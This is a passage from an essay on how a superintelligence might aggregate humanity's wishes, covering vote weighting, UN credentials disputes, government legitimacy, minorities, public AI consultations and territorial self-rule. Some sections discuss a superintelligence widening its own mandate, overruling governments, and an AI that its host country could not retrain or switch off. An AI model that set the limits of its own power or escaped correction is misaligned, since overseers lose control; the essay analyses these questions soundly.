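With proportional votes, Alder has two-thirds of the total and wins every time. People in Birch and Cedar get what they want only when Alder agrees, which is half the time. With one vote per country, each country is on the winning side three times in four. Averaged over all 150 million people, proportional votes give people what they want 83% of the time and equal votes 75%, but with equal votes a citizen of Cedar does as well as a citizen of Alder.

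Petróczy reports a general version of this result, from work by Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens. If everyone in a country has the same interests, proportional votes produce the most total welfare, and equal votes make individuals' expected welfare equal. Yukio Koriyama and colleagues give a reason to choose a rule between these two. If getting their way matters more to people who rarely get it than to people who usually do, maximising total welfare requires giving small states more votes per person than large ones.

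Agreement within countries favours votes in proportion to population if the aim is to give people equal influence, but it can favour the same number of votes for each state if the aim is for people to get their way equally often. Measuring only how often a vote is decisive leaves out this argument for small states.

Proportional votes would be a greater threat to small states if one country had a majority of the world's population, but none does. Tuvalu would have almost no influence, but it would still often be on the winning side if its people wanted what most others want. The danger is that on some questions they won't. Most of Tuvalu's land is only a few metres above the sea, so its people might want a superintelligence to stop the oceans rising at almost any cost, while the rest of the world prefers to spend the money elsewhere. The Centre for European Reform warns that a country that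 is persistently outvoted on sensitive topics may turn against the EU. A world vote would also depend on people continuing to accept the results.

Extra votes for small states are a rather clumsy way to protect Tuvalu from becoming uninhabitable. They help if other small states share its problem, as the Maldives and Kiribati do, but Monaco, Lesotho and Mongolia would get extra votes too. Even if every state had an equal vote, Tuvalu would have only one of 193. It would be better protected by a rule that nobody may choose a future that makes a country uninhabitable unless its people consent.

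The other argument for small states is that peoples, as well as persons, deserve equal respect. Machover notes that the EU is supposed to be a union of states as well as of people, and the study for the European Parliament describes base seats as a way to take account of "collective citizenries". Tuvaluans have their own language and customs. If a world vote ended their way of life, counting the 9,816 people affected wouldn't measure the whole loss.

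But states do not correspond well to peoples. Giving each state one vote would give Koreans two votes and Kurds none. The argument that peoples deserve an equal say supports giving each state a modest equal share in the formula, or adding a second count by state, much better than it supports giving Tuvalu the same weight as India.

### Fixed weights and growing populations

Anyone who bases votes on population has to decide when to count people. The Council of the EU updates its figures every January, which works well because European populations change slowly. Forethought argues that regular updates could be disastrous after AGI, because a country might add people very quickly, either as digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. The country that grew fastest could then take control. Forethought therefore recommends voting weights that differ between countries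 but stay fixed.

Giving states votes in proportion to the square root of their population would reduce the incentive to add people but not remove it. A country that multiplied its population by 10,000 would still get 100 times as many votes. Giving every country the same number of votes would remove that incentive but would reward countries for splitting up.

Forethought admits that fixed weights could eventually become very unfair. This would happen even without digital citizens. In 2023 Japan had 124 million people and was shrinking by about 0.5% a year, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 106 million and was growing by about 3.3%. If those rates continued for 25 years and the weights stayed at their 2023 level, each Japanese person would have about 2.6 times the weight of each Congolese person. Something similar happened in England, where Old Sarum, an abandoned hill town with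 a handful of voters, kept two seats in Parliament until 1832, while Manchester had none of its own.

A schedule of changing weights, agreed in advance, could prevent much of this. According to INED's *All countries*, the UN publishes population projections for every country up to 2100. If weights followed the 2024 projections, the Congo would gain votes as its population was expected to grow, but no government could gain extra votes by increasing its population faster than projected. The projections will be wrong in places, especially if AI greatly extends people's lives, so later corrections would need a limit on how much any country could gain. Such a schedule still seems fairer than freezing the weights completely.

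Fixed or scheduled weights protect countries from each other, but they don't protect a country's existing citizens from being outvoted by new ones. If Estonia had a fixed number of votes and then admitted a billion digital citizens, it would gain no votes in the world total, but the newcomers could outvote all 1.4 million human Estonians on their country's answer. Whoever could create or copy those citizens would control Estonia's votes. Under a person count, which doesn't limit each country's votes, they could control the entire world vote. Both designs therefore need a rule about which new beings may vote, and the organisers would have to agree on it before anyone could create voters easily.

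## Who answers for a country, and how well the answer reflects its people

In a vote among governments, an official would cast each country's votes, and the organisers would need to know which official to recognise. This is obvious for most countries, but in a few, two rival groups claim to be the government. The United Nations has to deal with this problem almost every year.

### How the UN decides who speaks for a state

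Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, a country's head of state, head of government or foreign minister issues *credentials*, a document naming the people who will represent it in the General Assembly. At each session, a committee of nine member states examines the credentials and reports to the Assembly, which decides whether to accept them. If another country objects to a representative, that person keeps their seat and rights until the Assembly decides.

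China, Russia and the United States always sit on the UN Credentials Committee, according to SAC-M's *Myanmar's representation in the United Nations* (2021), a briefing by international experts who support Myanmar's democracy movement. The committee usually checks only that the right person signed a delegation's credentials, not whether the government represents its people, so North Korea's envoys take their seats without difficulty. When two delegations claim the same seat, the committee also has to consider which side controls the country, which has democratic legitimacy, and which respects international law.

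The rule about signatures doesn't help much in those cases, because the committee can't tell whether the foreign minister signed until it has decided who the foreign minister is. The rule also works against people who win an election but never take office. In 2008 some of the winners of Myanmar's 1990 election, whose result the army had ignored, asked for the country's UN seat. The UN did nothing, because their letter didn't come from any of the three officials who may issue credentials.

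Two rival groups have claimed to represent Myanmar since the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. The ousted politicians formed a National Unity Government, and Myanmar's UN ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, sided with them. The UN General Assembly first deferred a decision on the country's seat in December 2021, without a vote, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*. It deferred again in 2022, when Libya's seat was also in dispute, as Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022) reported. The latest deferral came on 2 December 2026. The military-backed government wanted to replace Kyaw Moe Tun with a former colonel, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar's seat at the United Nations* (2026).

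Each deferral leaves the sitting ambassador in place. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), a statement by 191 organisations, welcomes the latest one as a principled decision that keeps the true voice of Myanmar's peoples at the UN, though the committee hadn't decided in anyone's favour. The ambassador's side bases its claim on the 2020 election, in which most Rohingya couldn't vote. The winner, Aung San Suu Kyi, had defended Myanmar against the genocide charge at the International Court of Justice in 2019. The National Unity Government has since promised the Rohingya citizenship, but they would have to trust it to keep that promise.

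Meanwhile, officials from the military government have represented Myanmar at the International Court of Justice since 2022. Myanmar has therefore had rival representatives in two UN bodies at once, and the organisers of a vote among governments would have to choose which body's choice of representative to follow.

Neither the Taliban nor the diplomat who holds Afghanistan's UN seat could credibly tell a superintelligence what Afghans want. The Taliban have governed since they took power in August 2021, but they have never held a national election and they bar girls from secondary school. The UN seat still belongs to Nasir Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat of the republic they overthrew, who has no working government behind him. *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026) reports that he did not address the Assembly in September 2026.

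The UN's earlier decisions don't follow one principle. After coups in Haiti in 1991, Sierra Leone in 1997 and Honduras in 2009, it kept the envoys of the civilian governments. But the Khmer Rouge, under whose rule well over a million Cambodians died, continued to represent Cambodia for about a decade after Vietnam drove them from power. SAC-M attributes this to Cold War politics. In 1997 the Assembly left Cambodia's seat empty while two rivals negotiated. SAC-M thinks an empty seat usually breaches the UN Charter, because it amounts to expelling the country.

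Putting off the decision about who holds a country's seat does limited harm in an assembly that meets every year and seldom passes binding resolutions. It would be a bad rule for a single vote on something irreversible, because whoever held the seats for Myanmar and Afghanistan that day would answer for more than 95 million people. The organisers of such a vote could instead record the two governments' answers as missing and try to ask the people themselves.

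### When a government may speak for its people

Most governments have no rival, but that doesn't show that they are entitled to answer for everyone they govern. Three philosophers have defended giving states this role, but each attaches a condition.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls imagines representatives choosing the rules for how peoples should deal with each other. They don't know how large or strong their own people is, so they can't favour it. Rawls thinks a border can matter even if its history is arbitrary, because somebody has to take responsibility for a territory and the size of its population. A people does this through its government.

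Rawls requires the people to be either liberal or "decent". A decent people needn't hold elections, but it must not be aggressive and must respect basic human rights. It also needs what he calls a consultation hierarchy, in which every group has representatives who can object to a policy, and officials have to give them a serious reply. His example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan.

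Critics such as Thomas Pogge asked why Rawls's representatives should stand for peoples instead of individuals. An individual who didn't know where she would be born would worry about ending up in an ill-treated minority, while someone representing a whole people might not. This objection is more serious for a superintelligence because it could change life inside every country, whereas Rawls's rules mostly concern what peoples owe each other.

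Thomas Christiano defends a fair association of democratic states. On his view, international rules are legitimate if states agree to them voluntarily, in negotiations where the strong don't simply dictate terms to the weak. He also requires each state to represent its people well, including minorities. He rejects a world parliament, at least for now, partly because people have unequal stakes in international decisions. A rule about cotton subsidies, for example, can ruin farmers in Mali while hardly affecting anyone in Norway.

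That reason is weaker for a question such as whether people go on dying of old age, because Malians and Norwegians have similar stakes in it. Consent would also mean less, since no country could opt out of a world that a superintelligence had transformed, whereas a state can usually stay out of a trade agreement it dislikes.

Philip Pettit holds that people are free when nobody has uncontrolled power over them. In his view, a state can govern without dominating its people if they share control over it equally. Its people then have a strong claim that outsiders shouldn't dominate it, provided the state is representative and effective enough to protect them. An unrepresentative government can't make this claim on its own behalf, although its people still have a claim to protection from foreign powers.

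### How many governments qualify

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*. They work with V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that combines the judgements of thousands of experts. To count as a democracy under V-Dem's definition, a country must at least hold free, fair and recurring elections in which everyone can vote and parties can compete. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the government. A closed autocracy doesn't hold multiparty elections for its rulers, while an electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that aren't free and fair.

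| Type of government | Share of humanity |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 7% |
| Other democracies | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | 28% |

At most 87 governments would therefore meet Christiano's condition, and they govern about a quarter of humanity. Pettit's demand for equally shared control is probably closer to liberal democracy, which only 600 million people live under. Rawls's condition is looser but harder to check, since no index measures whether officials reply seriously to dissent. A few autocracies might meet it, but the many that jail people for objecting clearly wouldn't.

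Among the countries that V-Dem rates, autocracies would have a narrow majority if each government had one vote. If votes were proportional to population, autocracies would have 74% of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority without any democracy's support.

These figures depend heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy. India's ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election, which doesn't happen in most autocracies, and the American organisation Freedom House rates it as partly free. If India counted as a democracy, the share of humanity living under autocracy would fall from 74% to about 56%, so more than half would still have a government that fails Christiano's test. India's reclassification also explains most of the rise since 2005, when the share was 50%.

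A country's type of government can also change quickly. Nord and colleagues find that the United States is no longer a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, and that 41% of humanity lives in countries that are becoming more autocratic. A list of qualifying governments would soon be out of date, and people would have to trust someone to revise it.

An unelected government might still report its people's wishes accurately, perhaps because it polls them carefully and fears unrest, while an elected government might not. In Britain's 2024 election, the Labour Party won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote. Turnout was about 60%, so only one registered voter in five voted for the new government. Those voters were choosing between whole programmes, and probably very few were considering questions such as whether to settle other planets.

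If the organisers used any one of these conditions to exclude countries, most of humanity would lose its vote because of how it is governed. A coalition of democracies has this problem. A government's failure to represent its people is a reason to find them a better spokesman or ask them directly, rather than to exclude them.

### How much people differ within countries and between them

Asking citizens directly means no official answers for them, but a single national answer may still not describe them well. It would describe them fairly well if people in the same country mostly shared their values and differed mainly from foreigners.

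In a 2011 paper, *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz tested how much people's values differ by country. They used three sets of surveys in which people rated how much they cared about things such as tradition, security and independence. The sets covered about 42,000 people in 67 countries, 42,000 in 19 European countries, and 85,000 in 62 countries. For most values, someone's country explained only about a tenth of the differences between people. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries, and only conformity looked much like a value that distinguishes national cultures.

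In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman combined 558 studies of work-related values, such as how readily people accept inequality or put a group's interests before their own. About 80% of the variation in these values lay within countries and 20% between them. They suggest that it often makes more sense to talk about the culture of a profession or a social class than of a country.

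Suppose humanity is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, and 20% of the variation in answers lies between countries. If we score a yes as 1 and a no as 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The variance between countries is a fifth of that, 0.05, and its square root is about 0.22. A typical country is therefore about 22 percentage points from an even split, with either 72% or 28% in favour.

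Suppose 72% of people in one country would answer yes to a question, and 72% of people in another would answer no. If each country reports only the majority's answer, the two reports will be opposites, and 28% of people in each country will disagree with the answer given for them. Yet two people picked at random, one from each country, would agree 40% of the time. Reporting the percentages would preserve this information.

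The 80% figure probably makes countries look more divided than they are. People answer surveys carelessly or change their minds from week to week, and this noise counts as variation within countries. If half of the 80 points were noise, 40 points of real variation would remain within countries, alongside the 20 points between them, so a person's country would explain a third of the real differences.

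National borders also correspond to differences in values. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012), Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede grouped 299 regions of 28 countries by their inhabitants' values. Most regions were grouped with others from the same country, even where a neighbouring country had a similar language or religion. A country's average values can therefore be distinctive even though its people's values vary a lot.

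Countries differ widely on some moral questions. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 94% of Swedes and 7% of Nigerians thought society should accept homosexuality. If we compare equal numbers of people from the two countries, about three-quarters of the variation in answers is between the countries, and a single answer for each country would describe its public well. *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, used surveys from 76 countries and found that countries had moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, especially on tolerance and self-expression.

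None of these surveys asked about living indefinitely or settling other planets, so nobody knows which pattern such questions would follow. The organisers could find out with a survey before choosing constituencies. If most countries were as divided as the average figures suggest, national answers would leave out much of the disagreement within them.

### Peoples outvoted at home

People who lose a national vote can be scattered across the country or belong to a group that loses repeatedly. About 476 million people, roughly 6% of humanity, are Indigenous. They live in some 90 countries and are a minority in nearly all of them.

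In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to create the Voice, a body that would advise parliament on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, who are just under 4% of the population. About 60% of voters said no. In some remote, mostly Indigenous communities, such as Wadeye and the Tiwi Islands, more than 80% said yes. If a superintelligence had asked the same question and taken one answer from each country, it would have recorded Australia's answer as no, with no record of these communities' support.

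The Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, are in a worse position. In a vote among governments, China's government would speak for them, even though it has detained huge numbers of them. An honest vote among China's citizens would help them very little, since Han Chinese outnumber them by more than a hundred to one.

Some peoples are a minority in several countries at once, such as the Sámi in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. If nearly all Sámi opposed a plan to mine the Arctic, their votes might not change any of the four national answers. If votes were counted by person instead of by country, theirs would add up across borders, but there are only about 100,000 Sámi, so they would still have almost no effect on the result.

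Counting people equally can't protect a small group from everyone else. One remedy is to represent the group separately. In New Zealand, voters of Māori descent can choose to join a Māori roll, whose voters elect their own members of parliament. In Norway, Sweden and Finland, Sámi voters on separate rolls elect Sámi parliaments. The organisers could use such rolls to report a group's answer beside its country's, and people could choose whether to join. But China is very unlikely to agree to a Uyghur roll, and a government could misuse the names on it.

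Another remedy is to require a group's consent on the matters that affect it most. Under the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states are already supposed to seek Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. The Sámi would then have a strong say over mining on their reindeer pastures, but not a veto over whether humanity settles Mars. As with Tuvalu, this seems to protect the group better than extra votes would, although people will disagree about which matters should need consent.

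### Whom AI developers have asked so far

Developers and researchers have consulted samples of the public about how AI models should behave, though nobody has held a world vote on AI. In one of the best-known examples, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The company used the results to train a research model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) notes that one clause, about being accessible to people with disabilities, later helped to train a model that the public could use.

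GlobalOpinionQA, also from Anthropic in 2023, took 2,556 questions from existing international surveys and compared a model's answers with those people in different countries had given. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told it to answer like someone from another country, its answers moved closer to those of people there but sometimes relied on stereotypes. A system that predicted people's wishes instead of asking them could make the same mistake.

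Later exercises reached more countries:

| Exercise | People and countries | How the organisers chose people | What they did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 in the US | Online panel, roughly matched to the adult population | Trained a research model, and used one clause in a released model |
| GlobalOpinionQA, 2023 | Existing answers from up to 138 countries | National survey samples | Tested whose opinions a model's answers resembled |
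| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | A sample meant to represent each country | Treated them as advice on its AI products |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 per round, in more than 60 countries | Online panels, with quotas to resemble the world's population | Published the data for anyone to use |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Online participants who could work in English | Changed parts of its rules for model behaviour |
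| Anthropic's interviews, published 2026 | About 81,000 in 159 countries | Users of its chatbot who volunteered | Published a report on what they hoped and feared |

The Global Dialogues, run by a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, come closest to a sample of humanity. But a round of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would include about 177 Indians, seven people from Myanmar and probably nobody from Tuvalu. A sample that size is enough to estimate the worldwide result to within about three percentage points, but it is far too small to estimate the result in most individual countries. A person count could therefore use a sample like this, but a citizenry vote would need about 1,000 people in each of 193 countries. That is feasible, since Gallup's World Poll already surveys about that many people in each of more than 140 countries.

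Online panels also miss the more than two billion people who don't use the internet. Anthropic's interviews were by far the largest exercise, and an AI system conducted them in 70 languages, which shows that interviewing on this scale has become practical. But the participants already used the company's product and had chosen to take part, so interviewing more people like them wouldn't have made the sample more representative.

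In each case the organisers decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI, for example, found that participants mostly agreed with its existing rules and adopted some of the changes they favoured, but not all. Ovadya and colleagues rank such arrangements by how much power an organisation gives up:

- *Level 0*: the organisation decides alone.
- *Level 1*: the public gives advice, on a question the organisation chose.
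- *Level 2*: the public's decision takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it under rules set beforehand.
- *Level 3*: the public's decision is binding.
- *Level 4*: certain events, such as the release of a new model, automatically start a binding public process.
- *Level 5*: the public also controls when and how such processes happen.

Companies' exercises in consulting people about their own models are at level 1. A superintelligence that deferred to humanity would have to be at level 3 or above, and choosing the constituencies is a level 5 decision. Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up too fast, because a binding process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants can commit everyone to a bad decision. Existing exercises are useful practice in asking people, but they provide little evidence about what happens when governments and companies have to obey the answer.

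### Asking citizens over their government's head

None of these exercises needed much from governments, but a binding vote would. A government might refuse to let a superintelligence consult its citizens, or insist that only its own answer counted.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, offer the clearest example of consulting people without governments as intermediaries. They define the *will of humanity* as the set of every person's considered preferences about possible futures, and suggest it as the target for a superintelligence if one comes to exist. They represent it as a table with one row for each person. Governments have no rows of their own and are instead grouped with companies and AI systems as powerful institutions that ought to follow people's will. They leave open how to combine the rows into a decision, so their proposal could still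 total the rows separately for each country.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why a person's own say might matter. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who identified the three choices designers face.) If experts could prove which rules an AI should follow, the proof would justify imposing them. Since people reasonably disagree about those rules, the justification has to come from somewhere else, and proponents of democratic methods hope to get it by letting everyone affected take part. Steingrüber and Baum think these proponents still have to show that an AI's rules can coerce people, that such coercion would be illegitimate, that participation would make it legitimate, and that experts couldn't do the same.

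A superintelligence with power over everyone could plainly coerce people, which settles the first point. On the third, it's hard to see how an Eritrean takes part in a decision when her government answers for her and she has never been able to vote it out.

Where the government is democratic, the case for bypassing it is much weaker. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes wider public participation in AI governance partly because it duplicates existing institutions and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A parliament can also hear evidence, amend a proposal and bargain with a minority, which a citizen can't do by answering a question on her phone. If a superintelligence consulted the public every week and followed the result, parliaments would gradually lose their purpose.

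Autocratic governments would argue that contacting their citizens interferes in their internal affairs. International law offers them limited support. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention, and asking someone a question isn't coercive. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also gives everyone the right to receive and impart ideas "regardless of frontiers". The UN Development Programme's 2024 survey on climate change, which reached more than 73,000 people in 77 countries, including China and Russia, is a milder precedent.

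But a government could reasonably object that a superintelligence might sway the people it polls. Pettit's worry about domination applies here too, because people who escape the control of their own rulers aren't free if a foreign company's machine can steer them instead. Independent observers from several countries would need to see the questions and a sample of the conversations, without learning who the respondents were.

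Answering could also put people in danger, and fear changes what they say. Researchers sometimes use a *list experiment* to deal with this. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. If the first group agrees with 1.4 on average and the second with 2.0, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own opinion on it. In a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that over 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

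This method could check whether a government's answer, or an open vote under its supervision, resembled what people really thought. It can't replace a ballot, because even the organisers don't know how any one person answered. It also needs large samples to give a precise result.

Much of the dispute becomes easier to resolve if the organisers decide separately whether to ask people and whether to act on their answers. Asking seems defensible everywhere, provided people can answer safely and the superintelligence uses the same method in Sweden as in Eritrea. The organisers could then publish each government's answer beside its people's. In a democracy, parliament would be expected to explain any gap between the two, and its decision could stand on matters that a later parliament can reverse. In an autocracy, the government's agreement alone shouldn't count as its people's consent.

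Acting against a government's wishes is harder to defend, even with good evidence that its people disagree with it. If a superintelligence carried out Afghans' answer over the Taliban's objection, the Taliban could punish them for it, and the system could protect them only by using force inside the country. People elsewhere would have to decide in advance whether they wanted it to have that power, because a system allowed to overrule the Taliban could one day overrule a parliament for the sake of its voters.

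## Leaving each state to govern itself, and letting borders change

A superintelligence that left each country to run its own internal affairs would rarely have reason to overrule a parliament. Territorial self-rule takes this approach, so it relies less on a common vote than the other designs do.

### How self-rule would work

The system would start with a list of states and a map of their borders. When a question concerned only one state, the system would find out what the people there wanted and help them do it. It would refuse to help any state attack or coerce another, and would stop a state that tried. Questions that crossed borders would go to some common procedure.

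More people get what they want when each state decides for itself. In the imaginary vote on lifespan, a single worldwide yes gives 91 million of the 150 million voters what they want. If each country follows its own majority, the total rises to 99 million, with 70 million in Alder, 18 million in Birch and 11 million in Cedar. The same reasoning often favours letting individuals decide instead of states. Here, letting each person decide about their own treatment would satisfy even more people, except those who care how long their neighbours live.

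*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses *subsidiarity*, the principle that authority should lie at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. Self-government also has value of its own, so a community may reasonably keep a task that a higher authority would do better. A superintelligence would by definition do nearly every task better than local officials, so Rost expects constant pressure to widen its mandate. Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between the states widened in a similar way, on a smaller scale. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered the wheat an Ohio farmer grew to feed his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. By that standard, very few of a country's affairs would count as internal.

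The system would also need a definition of interference. If Cedar bans life extension and clinics in Alder treat anyone who arrives, Cedar's government may say that Alder is undermining its law. Ireland had a similar dispute in 1992, when a court barred a 14-year-old rape victim from traveling to England for an abortion. The Supreme Court lifted the order, and later that year voters added the freedom to travel to the constitution.

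### A bargain before anyone wins

A country that had just built a superintelligence might see no reason to leave other countries alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, suggests that the United States and China could agree beforehand that whichever of them wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It argues that a country would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of controlling all of them.

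Those two options are worth the same on average, so the argument depends on diminishing returns. The first fifth of the world's resources would give a country safety and enormous wealth, while the last fifth would add much less. Suppose the value of a share is the square root of its size, the US has an 80% chance of winning, and the deal gives the US 80% and China 20% whoever wins.

| | Value without the deal | Value with the deal |
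|---|---|---|
| US, before the race ends | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| China, before the race ends | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| US, after winning | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| China, after losing | 0 | 0.45 |

Before the race ends, the US and China both gain from the deal. Once one of them has won, sharing would only leave it with less, so it no longer has a selfish reason to sign.

The opportunity also shrinks before the race is over, as one side becomes more likely to win. If the US has probability *p* of winning, it will accept a share *s* only if √*s* is at least *p*, so it would leave China at most 1 − *p*². That is 36% when *p* is 80%, about 10% when *p* is 95%, and about 2% when *p* is 99%.

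A leader who wants one ideology to rule everywhere may value the last fifth of the world as much as the first, and would then gain nothing from the deal. The deal also covers only two countries, which together have a little over a fifth of humanity, and dividing everything 80 to 20 between them leaves nothing for anyone else.

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson wants countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to bargain for the same protection. They would ask the US to build a superintelligence that refuses to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. They have leverage because the US needs their help against China, and they could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. This leverage will decline as the US pulls ahead, so he urges them to start early. Forethought argues that the leading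 project has its own reason to offer such assurances, because countries afraid of losing their sovereignty might otherwise steal the model, take short cuts on safety or attack the project.

Davidson concedes that the promise would bind the US only if the US could not break it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one or bombing its own data centres. In effect, the US would have handed military and political power to the AI for good. Other countries would also find it very hard to verify that the US could not break the promise, a task he compares to working out who would win a civil war. His objection applies to any version of territorial self-rule, because the system must be able to restrain the country that hosts it.

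### Which decisions each state can make alone

Some decisions are *divisible*, meaning states can choose differently without interfering with each other, while others must have one answer for everybody.

| Decision | Can states choose separately? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What schools teach | Mostly | The effects mostly stay at home |
| Taxes | Mostly | Companies and rich people can move |
| Life extension | Partly | Populations grow, and people travel for treatment |
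| The superintelligence's constitution | No | One system can't obey conflicting basic rules |
| Very dangerous weapons | No | One careless state endangers all the others |
| The atmosphere | No | Everyone shares it |
| Resources in space | No | What one state takes, others can't have |

Even decisions that each state could make for itself sometimes need a common rule. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, because companies had been shifting their profits to low-tax countries. But a country can still set its own income taxes, or choose whether to teach in one language or two, without other countries' agreement.

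Weapons are different. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on earth. It also discusses "mirror" bacteria, artificial microbes that human immune systems could hardly fight. If one country allowed people to make either, a ban everywhere else would be of little use.

Energy policy could also stop being an internal matter. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the earth, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by around 25°C, according to the same paper. A country could cause much of that warming from its own land without emitting carbon dioxide. In space, whoever arrives first could take resources that later arrivals need, so the paper proposes requiring broad international agreement for missions beyond the solar system.

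Even if every state had its own superintelligence, parts of the constitution would have to be shared. All of these systems would need the same rule against attacking other states, and somebody would have to check that they had it. Each system would also need a rule for whom to obey at home. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks what an AI instructed to follow both the US Constitution and the president should do when the two conflict. Under self-rule, the same problem arises when Cedar's parliament decides one thing and most of its citizens want another.

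Self-rule reduces the number of decisions that depend on disputes about who votes and how much each vote counts. The indivisible decisions still raise all these disputes, and they include some of the most important ones. Suppose a superintelligence could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Indians might want more cooling than Russians, but they share one atmosphere. If states voted on the amount, the organisers would have to decide whether Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, whether Somaliland votes separately from Somalia, and whether the generals or the exiles cast Myanmar's vote. They would also have to decide which roll should include a Rohingya refugee whose camp in Bangladesh floods.

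Someone also has to sort decisions into the two kinds, which is Miller's question of scope. Rost thinks the limits of the higher authority's powers must be explicit enough for a court to apply. If the superintelligence decided which matters were internal, it would be setting the limits of its own power.

### People persecuted by their own state

A 2023 Ugandan law punishes gay sex with life imprisonment and, in some cases, death, and polls suggest that most Ugandans disapprove of homosexuality. If a superintelligence deferred to Uganda's people on internal matters, it might help the police find gay men who can now hide. A government with such help would also depend less on humans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even dictators need supporters who could abandon them, while automated soldiers and police might obey any order.

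Enforcing non-interference would also rule out rescue from abroad. In 1979 Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin, whose regime had killed perhaps 300,000 Ugandans. A system that protected every border would have stopped the Tanzanians. Most invasions aren't rescues, so blocking all of them might still save many lives, but people with murderous governments would lose the chance of being rescued by a foreign army.

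One fix is a minimum set of rights that the system would never help anyone violate. Refusing to help with persecution is much less intrusive than sending in drones to prevent it, and it would leave persecuted people no worse off than they are now. But the world would have to agree on the list of rights, which is another indivisible decision, and Uganda's government would say that the list took away its self-rule.

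A guaranteed right to leave seems easier to accept because each country can still govern itself as it chooses. Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, finds that liberals who defend a broad right to secede may have to rely on this guarantee. If groups with illiberal values can form their own states, people in those states may have unequal rights and no protection except the right to leave.

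The Universal Declaration of Human Rights already says that everyone may leave any country, but it doesn't oblige any other country to let them settle. In the 1930s Nazi Germany pressed Jews to emigrate, and it didn't forbid them to leave until October 1941. But when delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France in July 1938 to discuss the refugees, almost all the countries declined to take many more, so being allowed to leave helped little if no country would admit you.

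A useful guarantee would therefore have to assign places in advance. The European Union tried something similar in 2015, when it planned to move 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member countries. It moved about 35,000, and Hungary took none. A superintelligence could make newcomers much cheaper to house and teach, but Hungary's government objected mainly to who the asylum seekers were. Forcing Hungary to admit them would breach self-rule, since governments regard control over entry as one of their most basic powers. The organisers could make accepting a quota of refugees a condition of the system's protection, and governments would be most likely to agree while they were still unsure of their own safety.

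Prisoners can't use a right to leave, and neither can children whose parents stay, even if another country would admit them. People who flee persecution lose their homes, and the state that persecuted them keeps their land, as Myanmar has kept the Rohingya's.

### What a permanent map would stop

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Some of the increase came from old countries that joined late, such as Italy, Japan and Switzerland. Most of the rest came from the end of the European empires and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. A few states have also merged, as the two Yemens did in 1990. The newest member, South Sudan, joined in 2011, and the UN had never before gone fifteen years without a new one. New states now form less often, but the independence votes in Iraqi Kurdistan and Scotland are signs that the process hasn't finished.

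In 1945 about 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories. If a superintelligence had begun to enforce that year's borders, these territories would have become independent only where the empires chose to let them go. Britain might have left India anyway, but France fought for nearly eight years to keep Algeria. The superintelligence would also have prevented the Indian invasion that helped Bangladesh break away from Pakistan in 1971. Many of these changes cost a huge number of lives, so a peaceful way of changing borders would be far better. Enforcing borders without one would trap people in states they don't want to belong to.

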